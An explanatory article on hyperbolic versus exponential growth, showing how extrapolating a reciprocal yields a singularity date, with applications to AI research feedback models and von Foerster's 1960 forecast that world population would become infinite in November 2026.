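# Hyperbolic and exponential growth in long-run forecasting: why extrapolating a reciprocal gives a singularity date

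## Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In both exponential and hyperbolic growth, a quantity gains more each year than it gained the year before. People often call both "exponential", and the two are hard to tell apart over a short span. An exponentially growing quantity stays finite at every date, but a hyperbolically growing one becomes infinite on a particular date, which two measurements are enough to determine. This calculation appears in studies of world population, economic history and progress in artificial intelligence. Its most famous result dates from 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

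### The two growth laws

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time divided by its present size. A town of 10,000 people that gains 200 in a year grows at 2% a year. If it keeps gaining 200 people a year, its growth rate falls, reaching 1% when the population is 20,000. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to reach twice its present size.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant growth rate. Write x for the quantity, dx/dt for its increase per unit of time and k for the constant rate:

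(1/x) · dx/dt = k, which gives x(t) = x₀ · e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the size at time zero. Every doubling takes the same time, roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. At 2% a year a town doubles in about 35 years, whether it starts with 10,000 people or 10 million.

Hyperbolic growth, in its simplest form, is growth at a rate proportional to size. When the quantity has doubled, its growth rate has doubled too:

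(1/x) · dx/dt = kx, which gives x(t) = C / (t* − t)

C is a constant equal to 1/k, and t* is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, sets the two equations side by side to show that they differ only by an extra factor of x on the right-hand side.

That extra x reflects a difference in mechanism. The growth rate stays constant when each member of a population multiplies independently, as in the example in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) of a virus whose carriers double in number every week. The growth rate rises when members also speed up one another's growth. In Roodman's account of economic history, people pass on useful ideas through language, some of those ideas, such as printing, help other ideas spread, and a larger economy has more capacity to innovate.

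The growth rate need not rise in exact proportion to size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a study of feedback loops in AI research, uses the more general equation dx/dt = kx^r. Growth is exponential when r is 1 and slower than exponential when r is between 0 and 1. When r is above 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date. Dividing the equation by x gives the growth rate, kx^ε, where ε = r − 1. The feedback exponent ε is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for the simple hyperbola.

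### From 10 to 20 in fifty years

Suppose a quantity is 10 in year 0 and 20 in year 50. The exponential curve through both points is x = 10 · 2^(t/50), and the simple hyperbola through them is x = 1,000 / (100 − t).

| Year | Exponential | Its growth rate | Hyperbola | Its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.4% | 10 | 1% |
| 25 | 14.1 | 1.4% | 13.3 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 20 | 1.4% | 20 | 2% |
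| 75 | 28.3 | 1.4% | 40 | 4% |
| 90 | 34.8 | 1.4% | 100 | 10% |
| 99 | 39.4 | 1.4% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 40 | 1.4% | infinite | infinite |

Between years 0 and 50, the hyperbola is always less than 6% below the exponential. Historical data are seldom good enough to reveal such a small gap. Nielsen reports that independent estimates of world population between AD 400 and 1850, a period with unusually good figures, differ from their average by up to 10%. Someone who had only such estimates for years 0 to 50 could not tell which curve the quantity was following. By year 75 the hyperbola is 41% above the exponential, by year 90 it is nearly three times as high, and by year 99 it is 25 times as high.

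The exponential doubles every 50 years, while each doubling of the hyperbola takes half as long as the last. The hyperbola takes 50 years to go from 10 to 20, then 25 years to reach 40, then 12½ years to reach 80, and so on. The sum of these times never exceeds 100 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 100 and grows without limit as that year approaches.

For the same reason, a single doubling time cannot describe a hyperbola, and Nielsen warns against applying the "rule of 70" (dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate) to anything but exponential growth. In year 50 the example hyperbola grows at 2% a year, so the rule gives a doubling time of 35 years, but the doubling actually takes 25. On a simple hyperbola the rule overstates the doubling time by about 40% at every date because it leaves out the acceleration during the doubling.

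### What a singularity date is

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula gives an infinite value, and the singularity date, t*, is the date at which a fitted formula reaches that point. Ord observes that futurists use "singularity" for a turning point in the history of technology, often with an almost mystical undertone. In his paper, the word means only that the curve has a vertical asymptote, a vertical line that the curve approaches but never touches. The date is a property of the formula and implies nothing about machines or minds.

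Close to t*, the formula stops describing anything real. The hyperbola in the example passes 10,000 about five weeks before year 100 and a million about nine hours before. In year 101 it gives minus 1,000. Ord is not sure that anyone who works with such models expects the quantity to become infinite; they expect the model to diverge from reality before then.

There are two general reasons to agree with them. The first is that most growing things meet a ceiling. An exponential curve often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as space, food or customers run out, and a hyperbola can end the same way. The second is that a hyperbola needs doubling times that shorten without limit, but real processes take time. Children take years to grow up, and inventions take years to spread. If x in the example were a number of people, the doubling that begins in year 75 would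 have to finish in 12½ years, before a child born at its start had grown up. Ord turns this into a theorem about growth that proceeds in rounds. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, the total is finite. The total can become infinite by a given date only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reaches a similar view by analogy with turbulence in fluids, where a regular pattern holds over a wide range of scales but fails at the smallest. He expects population growth to leave its hyperbola once the time left before t* is about as long as a human life.

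The singularity date is useful partly because it measures how fast growth is accelerating. Yakovenko shows that on a simple hyperbola the growth rate equals one divided by the time left before t*, so fifty years before t* the quantity grows by a fiftieth of itself per year. The growth rate doubles each time half the remaining time passes. If the trend holds, the growth rate will therefore double within twenty-five years when the singularity date is fifty years away, but will take two hundred and fifty years to double when the date is five hundred years away.

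The date also limits how long the trend can last. Whatever has kept the quantity on its hyperbola must change before t*, so if t* is thirty years away, the pattern must end in less than thirty years. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The hyperbola is equally compatible with the quantity then settling into exponential growth, levelling off or collapsing.

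Some economists have rejected the whole formula because it produces an infinity. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his theory of growth, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". Roodman answers that an infinity shows where a model becomes inaccurate, much as the equations of classical physics become inaccurate only at very high speeds. Solow's objection refutes any forecast that the quantity will actually become infinite at t*. It has less force against using a hyperbola for the years before t*, because a curve that fails shortly before its singularity date may already have covered an enormous range of sizes. If the quantity in the example followed its hyperbola until year 99 and then stopped growing, the formula would have correctly described a hundredfold increase. The exponential through the same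 two starting points would have given a fourfold increase.

### The same numbers on two kinds of plot

On a plot with a linear vertical axis, both curves stay almost flat for a long time and then shoot up, a shape often called a hockey stick. This shape is poor evidence of either kind of growth, because a curve steepens whenever the yearly gain increases, and the yearly gain can increase while the growth rate falls. Suppose, for example, that the square root of a quantity rises by the same amount every year. If the quantity passes through the points 10 and 20 from the example, it reaches 14.6 in year 25 and 33.4 in year 100. Its plot steepens throughout, but its growth rate falls from 1.7% to 0.9% a year.

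The point where the curve seems to take off is also misleading, because it depends on where the graph ends. Drawn from year 0 to year 500, the exponential in the example ends at 10,240. Its value in year 250 is 320, or 3% of the full height, so the first half looks nearly flat. If the graph instead ends at year 250 and is stretched to fill the page, those same years show a steep climb, although the growth rate was 1.4% throughout. Hyperbolas are even more misleading. Nielsen attributes a good deal of confusion in economic and population history to the fact that they seem to have a slow part and a fast part, when a single equation produces both.

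Exponential and hyperbolic growth are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal distances to equal multiplications. The step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000, so the steepness of a line shows the growth rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, while hyperbolic growth curves upward. In the hyperbolic example, the quantity doubles in the first fifty years, doubles again in the next twenty-five, and grows tenfold between years 90 and 99.

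Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) examines two economic records on a logarithmic scale. Output per person in the United States since 1870 forms a nearly straight line, growing about 2% a year. Gross world product, the estimated value of everything the world economy produces in a year, forms a line that grows steeper over the last two thousand years. Roodman traces gross world product back to 10,000 BCE, estimating it at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices at that date and about $74 trillion in 2019. On an ordinary plot, his series is almost flat for most of its length and then rises sharply. On a logarithmic plot, it still curves well away from the best-fitting straight line.

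An upward bend on a logarithmic scale shows that the growth rate has risen. Growth whose rate keeps rising is called super-exponential. Hyperbolic growth is one kind, but other kinds never become infinite. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure follows the formula e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. In another of his examples, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of size instead of to size itself. This gives an exponential of an exponential, which also has no singularity date. A plot of the reciprocal (one divided by the quantity) is needed to identify hyperbolic growth, because a simple hyperbola then becomes a straight line falling towards zero.

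### What the forecaster has to choose

The example specified the quantity, the years and the curve, but a real forecaster has to choose them. Davidson shows that the forecast depends heavily on these choices. Extrapolating the trend in American output per person since 1870 gives continued growth of about 2% a year and no singularity date. Extrapolating the curve that Roodman fitted to gross world product since 10,000 BCE gives infinite output in 2047. Each curve fits its own data well. Davidson gives some weight to both, relying on the recent data for the near future and more on the long-run data for distant dates.

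The forecaster must then choose a fitting method. Only one simple hyperbola passes through two points, but a historical series has dozens of uncertain points, and no hyperbola passes through all of them. The singularity date therefore depends on how much weight the forecaster gives a rough estimate for the Middle Ages relative to a good one for last year. The forecaster must also choose which rival models to compare with the hyperbola. These should include an exponential curve and the super-exponential laws without a singularity. At year 50 of the example, an exponential and a hyperbola would both have fitted the two measurements exactly, but only the hyperbola has a singularity date.

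## Why the reciprocal reaches zero on a fixed date

The quantity that is 10 in year 0 and 20 in year 50 has reciprocals of 0.10 and 0.05. The reciprocal falls by 0.05 in fifty years, or 0.001 a year, and at that pace it loses the remaining 0.05 by year 100. A quantity with a reciprocal close to zero is very large, and when the reciprocal is zero the quantity is infinite. For any two measurements, x₁ in year t₁ and x₂ in year t₂, the same calculation gives

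t* = (x₂t₂ − x₁t₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

For the example this is (20 × 50 − 10 × 0) / (20 − 10), or year 100.

The calculation works only if the reciprocal falls at a steady pace. On a simple hyperbola it does. A small increase dx lowers the reciprocal of x by dx/x², so the same increase has less effect when x is larger. But the yearly increase, kx², grows by the same factor that the effect shrinks, so the reciprocal always falls by k a year. In the example k is 0.001. At size 10 the quantity gains 0.1 a year, which lowers the reciprocal by 0.1/100, or 0.001. At size 100 it gains 10 a year, which lowers the reciprocal by 10/10,000, again 0.001.

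The reciprocal's yearly fall is roughly the yearly gain in x divided by x². On an exponential curve, the gain rises only in proportion to x, so the fall gets smaller as x grows. The reciprocal halves every fifty years, from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025, and gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.

### The general growth equation

The economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate of world population rose roughly in proportion to its size over the long run, as Ord recounts, but the feedback could be weaker or stronger elsewhere. The general equation is

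dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

with a feedback exponent ε above zero. The reciprocal is no longer a straight line unless ε is 1, but another power of x is. By the chain rule,

d(x^(−ε))/dt = −ε · x^(−ε−1) · dx/dt = −εk

The powers of x cancel, so x^(−ε) falls by the same amount, εk, every year. Starting from x₀ in year 0, it follows the line

x^(−ε) = x₀^(−ε) − εkt

This line meets zero at t* = x₀^(−ε) / (εk), and there x is infinite. Solving for x gives the curve itself:

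x(t) = [εk(t* − t)]^(−1/ε)

With ε = 1, x^(−ε) is the reciprocal, and the curve is the simple hyperbola C / (t* − t).

The singularity date depends heavily on ε. Every curve in this table passes through 10 in year 0 and 20 in year 50.

| ε | Growth rate in year 50 | Time to the next doubling | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0% | 12.5 years | year 67 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 25 years | year 100 |
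| 0.5 | 1.7% | 35 years | year 171 |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 47 years | year 747 |
| 0 (exponential) | 1.4% | 50 years | none |

A straight line through the two reciprocals reaches zero in year 100 whatever the true exponent is. If ε is 0.5, the reciprocal follows a parabola that flattens out as it nears zero, which it reaches 71 years after the line does. If ε is 2, the reciprocal bends downward and reaches zero 33 years before the line does. A third measurement would show which way the reciprocal bends, and so whether the date is too early or too late. A forecaster with good reason to believe ε is 0.5 can plot 1/√x instead and extend that line.

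### The time left

A short formula gives the time left without any need to know k. The growth rate, which this section writes as g, is kx^ε. The time left from size x is x^(−ε) / (εk). Multiplying the two leaves 1/ε, so

τ = 1 / (εg)

With ε = 1, this is the rule Yakovenko gives for the simple hyperbola. The curve with ε = 0.5 grows at 1.66% a year in year 50, so the time left is 1/(0.5 × 0.0166), or about 120 years. That puts the singularity at about year 170, close to year 171 in the table.

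In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec solved a set of cases that confirm the formula. In each case, x starts at 1 and has a growth rate of x^(1/n), so ε is 1/n and the initial growth rate is 1. The solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n, as the formula's 1/ε predicts. As n grows, the feedback weakens and the singularity comes later, but its date is finite for every finite n. The curve becomes the exponential e^t only in the limit where ε is zero.

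The units of x cancel, so counting people or billions of people gives the same result. The time left is inversely proportional to both the growth rate and ε. For a quantity growing at 3% a year, it is 33 years if ε is 1, 67 years if ε is 0.5 and 333 years if ε is 0.1. Halving the growth rate would double each of these figures. The formula needs the growth rate of the fitted curve, because one bad year in which growth fell from 3% to 1.5% would otherwise double the estimated time left, even though a single year is weak evidence of a change in the trend.

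### Doublings that shrink

The finite date is easier to accept when the growth is broken into doublings. Going from x to 2x uses up a fraction 1 − 2^(−ε) of the time left. The fraction is the same for every doubling, so each one takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last. If the first takes D years, all of them together take

D + D · 2^(−ε) + D · 2^(−2ε) + … = D / (1 − 2^(−ε))

With ε = 1, the total is 2D. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 10D. Some forecasts of AI progress make this kind of assumption.

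Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) was an early application to AI. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists. He reasoned that once AI systems matched the human community in size, the combined workforce would be twice as large and the halving time would drop to two years. Ord gives a simplified version in which digital researchers do all the work. If the first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years, the researchers then run twice as fast and produce the next doubling in 1 year, the one after that in half a year, and so on, for a total of 4 years.

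Solomonoff's own equations also include spending on machines, which he measured by how much research capacity it would buy in a year at the starting price. If a year's spending would buy capacity equal to that of the whole human community, the singularity date is a little over 4½ years away. With a tenth of that spending it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21½. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling machine prices make up for most of the missing money.

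### Growth that is only partly self-reinforcing

Many real processes would grow even without feedback. Moravec had looked at such a case earlier. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers do all the work, and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, speed follows a simple hyperbola. The version that he thought most realistic combines the two, with people working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Speed then obeys

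dx/dt = gx + kx²

Here g stands only for the constant part of the growth rate. The other part, kx, rises with size.

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, solve the same equation as an approximation to a model of population growth. In the notation used here, the singularity date is

t* = (1/g) · ln(1 + g/(kx₀))

years after the start, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near that date the constant part hardly matters and the curve approaches a simple hyperbola.

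Long before the singularity date, the feedback can be almost invisible. Suppose the constant part of the growth rate is 1% a year and the feedback initially adds 0.01 percentage points. After 200 years the quantity has grown nearly eightfold, but its growth rate has risen only from 1.01% to 1.08%, a change too small to distinguish from exponential growth in rough historical data. The growth rate reaches 2.2% by year 400, and the singularity date is year 462.

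A long exponential record is therefore compatible with a later singularity. Extrapolating the reciprocal from the exponential stretch also gives a poor estimate of the date. In this case, a straight line through the reciprocals for years 0 and 200 reaches zero in year 229, more than two centuries too early. Moravec himself thought it too optimistic to assume that every piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. The singularity remained under some weaker versions of the assumption, but disappeared when speed rose only in proportion to knowledge.

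### Rising growth rates without a singularity

A general test covers all these equations. Let the yearly gain be any positive function of size, so that dx/dt = f(x). At size x, a small gain dx takes dx/f(x) years. Adding up the times for all the small gains between the present size x₀ and infinity gives the time to the singularity:

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to infinity

The quantity becomes infinite at a finite date only if the integral is finite, in which case the integral's value is the time left. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Mathematicians call it Osgood's test, as in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010).

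The integral gives the total time the quantity takes to grow to infinity. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. With a feedback exponent above zero, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the previous one's time, so the total is finite and the quantity reaches infinity on a fixed date.

Between these cases are equations for which the doubling times shrink towards zero but still add up to infinity. The standard example is

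dx/dt = x · log x

The growth rate is log x, which rises without limit. If L = log x, then dL/dt = L, so L grows exponentially and x is an exponential of an exponential, x₀^(e^t). Squaring x always takes the same time, so x takes as long to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. Starting from 2, the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, .... There is no singularity date because the sum of that series grows without limit, though very slowly.

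Slightly stronger feedback restores the singularity date. Moravec found that a growth rate of 1 + log x gives a double exponential with no singularity, but squaring that rate, to (1 + log x)², gives a curve that becomes infinite at t = 1. These cases are selected from a table in Ord's paper.

| Yearly gain, f(x) | Shape of x over time | Singularity date? |
|---|---|---|
| √x | t² | No |
| x | e^t | No |
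| x · log x | e^(e^t) | No |
| x · (log x)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| x^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | Yes |
| x² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^x | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

Two simpler criteria in *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) show how narrow the gap is between exponential growth and growth with a singularity. A singularity requires the growth rate, f(x)/x, to rise without limit. It is certain if f(x) grows at least as fast as x raised to some power above 1. The equation with x · log x meets the first criterion but not the second.

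Ord can imagine a process in this zone. Suppose x is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of x because ideas spread only weakly between them. The growth rate is then proportional to log x. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil thought this equation more plausible than one with a singularity, because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord concedes that duplicated effort, or ideas becoming harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow zone.

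The integral in this test runs over every size up to infinity, but measurements cover only the sizes a quantity has already reached. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the equation, no measurement over a finite range can confirm or rule out a singularity. A growth rate that rises with size is limited evidence for one.

The model in Zaccone and colleagues shows how far the singularity date can move when the equation changes only at sizes not yet reached. In their full equation the growth rate is g · e^(Kx), where K measures the strength of the feedback. While Kx is small, this is nearly g(1 + Kx), which is the partly self-reinforcing equation above. Suppose g is 1% and Kx starts at 0.1. The initial growth rate is then 1.105% in the full equation and 1.1% in the approximation, a difference too small to detect in any historical series. The blow-up integral puts the singularity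 in year 182 for the full equation and year 240 for the approximation. Zaccone and colleagues therefore treat von Foerster's hyperbola as a local approximation that fails as its singularity date approaches.

### Feedback that works in rounds

Every equation so far assumes that growth immediately speeds up further growth. In practice, a gain takes time to feed back into growth. For example, a company must train an AI model before the model can help build its successor. Ord's main argument is that these delays make a singularity much harder to reach than the continuous equations suggest.

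If the feedback in the example hyperbola works in rounds of 25 years, the quantity grows far faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. The size at the start of each round sets the yearly gain, which stays constant until the next round. The quantity reaches 16.4 in year 50, compared with 20 on the original hyperbola, and 36.5 in year 100, when the original is infinite. It then reaches 192 in year 150 and about 32,000 in year 200.

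The same problem arises when solving such equations on a computer. The simplest method, the Euler scheme, moves forward in equal time steps, which act like rounds of fixed length. According to *Numerical Solution of a parabolic system with blowup of the solution* (2009), it "cannot blow up in a finite time", even when the exact solution does. *The Fujita exponent for finite difference approximations* (2024) shortens each step as the quantity grows, so that every step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The steps then shrink by a constant factor too, so their total length is finite and the computed solution has its own singularity date. In the example, that date is year 101 if each step adds 1%, and year 200 if each step doubles the quantity. In the doubling version, the steps last 100 years, 50 years, 25 years and so on, halving each time as in Solomonoff's example.

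Ord's theorem states exactly when growth in rounds has a singularity. He calls the length of a round its generation time and sets two conditions, both of which must hold:

- The Zeno condition is that the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before a fixed date. The name refers to the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many stages.
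- The boundlessness condition is that the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity, so that the quantity eventually passes every level.

The Zeno condition is much harder to meet than the boundlessness condition. Generation times can approach zero and still add up to infinity. If the rounds last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, the first million rounds take about 14 years, but the total has no limit. But if they last 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on, infinitely many rounds take 2 years. Under the boundlessness condition, the gain per round can stay constant or even shrink, as long as the gains add up to infinity.

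Greatly exceeding one condition does not make up for failing to meet the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round lasts 1/n and multiplies the quantity x by 2^x. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to x. Only the second loop has a singularity, even though its gains are far smaller.

Whether growth has a singularity date is a poor guide to its speed. If the rounds are measured in years and the multiplying loop starts at 1, it reaches 2,048 after three rounds, in less than two years. The adding loop reaches its singularity after about 100 years, but a day before that date it has gained only about 1,050. Over any forecast of a few decades, the multiplying loop grows far faster, even though it has no singularity.

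The same reasoning explains why a shrinking doubling time is not enough to produce a singularity. Suppose a quantity starts at 2 and is squared every year, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The quantity doubles once in the first year, then two, four and eight times in the following years, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1½. These doubling times shrink in the same proportions as Solomonoff's, but his halve after every doubling, while these halve after every year, and each year contains twice as many doublings as the last. The quantity grows very fast but is finite at every date, so a forecaster has no singularity date to calculate.

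A fixed delay rules out a singularity even if rounds overlap, as they do in reality. Births happen every day and research teams finish their work at different times, so the total rises smoothly. Ord's paper covers this case with an equation in which the present gain depends on the size of the quantity a fixed time earlier. For a singularity to occur, the delay has to shrink towards zero fast enough.

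### How long a hyperbola can remain accurate

Defenders of continuous models can accept the theorem and still use a hyperbola, because the rounds matter little while they are short compared with the time left before the singularity. Ord himself gives the example of a microphone that picks up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume steps up about every tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well enough for most purposes.

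With rounds of one year instead of 25, the quantity is about 1% below the hyperbola in year 50, 5% below in year 75 and 17% below in year 90. In year 100 it is about 300. The continuous formula is accurate for most of the century and fails badly only in roughly the last decade. With 25-year rounds, the quantity is already 18% below in year 50. A singularity date ten rounds away is therefore a much weaker basis for a forecast than one a hundred rounds away.

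Ord counts a hyperbola as a successful model if it both predicts a large range of sizes better than equally simple curves do and explains why growth is so fast. Solomonoff read his own equations this way. He took the infinity as a sign that they would break down, but still thought research capacity would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the singularity date.

Ord expects hyperbolic growth in AI research to break down as the generation time approaches a floor. Some loops are very short, such as an AI system rewriting the software around it in seconds, but he thinks they would soon run out of improvements unless slower steps, such as training new models or making better chips, also advanced. Growth is super-exponential while generation times are shrinking. As they approach the floor, growth could settle into a new and much faster exponential, and later level off.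 The growth rate would rise more slowly near the floor, so a hyperbola fitted to the early acceleration would overestimate growth even before the acceleration ended. Ord therefore recommends tracking generation times directly, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them.

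## World population and the date 13 November 2026

The best-known singularity date comes from *Doomsday* (1960), in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population. The curve became infinite late in 2026, a date that has now passed. Population stayed fairly close to the curve for about three decades and then fell far below it. The growth rate had started to fall thirty years before that.

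### From 24 estimates to a date

The calculation began with the population's growth rate, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. If everyone has the same chance of having a child in a given year and the same chance of dying, this rate stays constant and the population grows exponentially. Biologists often assume instead that the growth rate falls as a population gets larger, because animals compete for food and space. The population then follows an S-shaped curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes reasonably well.

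Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that people might be an exception because they can communicate. Communication allows people to form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then cope better with hazards and live in better conditions, so its growth rate would rise with its size:

growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

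Here N is the world population, and a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. The power of N in this equation, 1/k, is the feedback exponent ε. Solving the equation gives

N = K / τ^k

where τ is the time left before the singularity date and K is another constant. If k is 1, the curve is the simple hyperbola. A larger k means weaker feedback, so a k of 2 corresponds to an ε of 0.5.

The estimates ran from the time of Christ to 1958, although a note adds that the calculations left out 1958 itself. The three researchers first discarded figures that seemed to be copies of other figures, since a copied estimate would count twice. They then used the method of least squares, which chooses the constants that make the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The results were:

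- singularity date: 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K: (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k: 0.990 ± 0.009

The root-mean-square deviation, a measure of the typical gap between the curve and the estimates, was about 7%. The fit allowed any value of k, but the result was within 1% of the simple hyperbola, with an ε of 1.01.

The formula's growth rate is 0.99/τ, or about 1.5% a year in 1960. The article's general equation gives the time to the next doubling as (1 − 2^(−1/k)) · τ, or 0.503τ, but the article mistakenly prints 0.445τ. For 1960, the correct coefficient gives a doubling time of 34 years instead of 30.

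The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The estimate of 2026.87 does fall in the middle of November, but its margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032.

Von Foerster and his colleagues plotted population against the time left until the singularity, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall on a straight line only if the singularity date is right. Yakovenko objects that this plot works well for measuring k but poorly for finding the date, because the date has to be chosen before the plot can be drawn. He plots the reciprocal of population instead, and knew of no paper in demography that had done so.

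The formula fitted two thousand years of data, but von Foerster and colleagues showed that it gives absurd results when run much further back. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers of their time thought the universe was about 24 billion years old. Von Foerster's group explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back.

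### Charlemagne's forecast

To show that the date was stable, von Foerster and colleagues imagined earlier rulers making the same calculation. They claimed that, with the formula and the population evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated that their own 1960 prediction was accurate to about 10 years.

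Most of this improvement comes from the date getting closer. If Charlemagne made his forecast in 800, Elizabeth I in 1600 and Napoleon in 1800, their errors would be 24%, 26% and 13% of the time left until the date. The error in the 1960 forecast is 15%, so the relative error did not fall from Charlemagne to Elizabeth I or from Napoleon to 1960.

The exercise also assumes that Charlemagne had an equation nobody had until 1960 and population figures nobody in 800 could have collected accurately enough. It compares each forecast with the date from the 1960 fit. Agreement with that date shows that the estimates lie near one hyperbola, but it does not show whether population would stay on it after 1960.

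Modern population estimates make the agreement look weaker. The curve that Yakovenko fitted to them gives about 190 million people at the time of Christ, 300 million in 800 and 540 million in 1600. A simple hyperbola through the first two points becomes infinite around 2170, about 140 years after the 2026 date. Replacing the figure for 800 with the one for 1600 moves the date to about 2470. On these figures, a forecast made in Elizabeth I's time would have missed the 2026 date by more than four centuries, a larger error than one made in Charlemagne's time.

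### Letters, replies and the word "forecast"

*Science*, which had published the article, printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The historian Alan MacEachern describes the dispute in *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026).

Demographers objected that a population's doubling time might get much shorter but could never be less than the nine months of a pregnancy, according to a retrospective in *Science* quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). This is correct, but it rules out only the last year and a half of the curve, because the formula's doubling time does not reach nine months until May 2025. The time children take to grow up sets a stricter limit. If a population needs about 25 years to double, the formula fails from 1977,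 when fifty years remain before the singularity date. This limit is rough, since a population with large families and few early deaths can double somewhat faster.

In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn dismissed the forecast in the same journal. According to The Week, he expected it to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Its predictions of population size held up for about thirty years, but the extrapolation depended on the growth rate continuing to rise, and that rate peaked in 1963.

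The three researchers defended both their mathematics and their conclusions. Umpleby (1990), in *The scientific revolution in demography*, cites a June 1961 reply, *Population Density and Growth*, and a two-page 1962 article, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. In demography, a projection calculates what follows from stated assumptions, so it can be correct even if the population it describes never exists. A forecast also claims that the assumptions will hold.

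The 1960 article contains both a projection and a forecast. Its subtitle is a projection because the infinite population is conditional on the growth pattern of the previous two thousand years continuing. The statement in the text that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" is a forecast. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity in 66 years. He wanted to draw attention to the trouble that any population with accelerating growth would eventually face. He proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by means such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

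Other people used the date as if it were an ordinary forecast. According to The Week, a chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to use pesticides to help feed the coming population. In 1971 it appeared in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court, as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to favour population growth.

The same confusion persists over a newer population equation by the physicist Zaccone and a co-author, described in IFLScience's *Seen reports that the global population is set to halve by 2064*. They stress that the halving is a possible worst case, not a prediction.

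### The formula against the record

The table compares world population under the 1960 formula with the actual population, in billions. It also includes an exponential curve that starts from the formula's population and growth rate at the beginning of 1960, 2.79 billion and 1.48% a year.

| Year | 1960 formula | Exponential from 1960 | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
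| 1980 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The actual figures for 1975 and 1980 come from *لماذا حدد علماء في 1960 الـ13 من نوفمبر 2026 لنهاية العالم؟* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The others are rounded UN estimates.

For three decades the formula underestimated the population. In 1980 it was about 10% too low. In 2000 it was about 12% too high, though still closer than the exponential. By 2020 it gave more than three times the actual population, while the exponential was only 14% too low. For mid-2025 the formula gives 131 billion people, which NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) compared with a UN estimate of about 8.2 billion.

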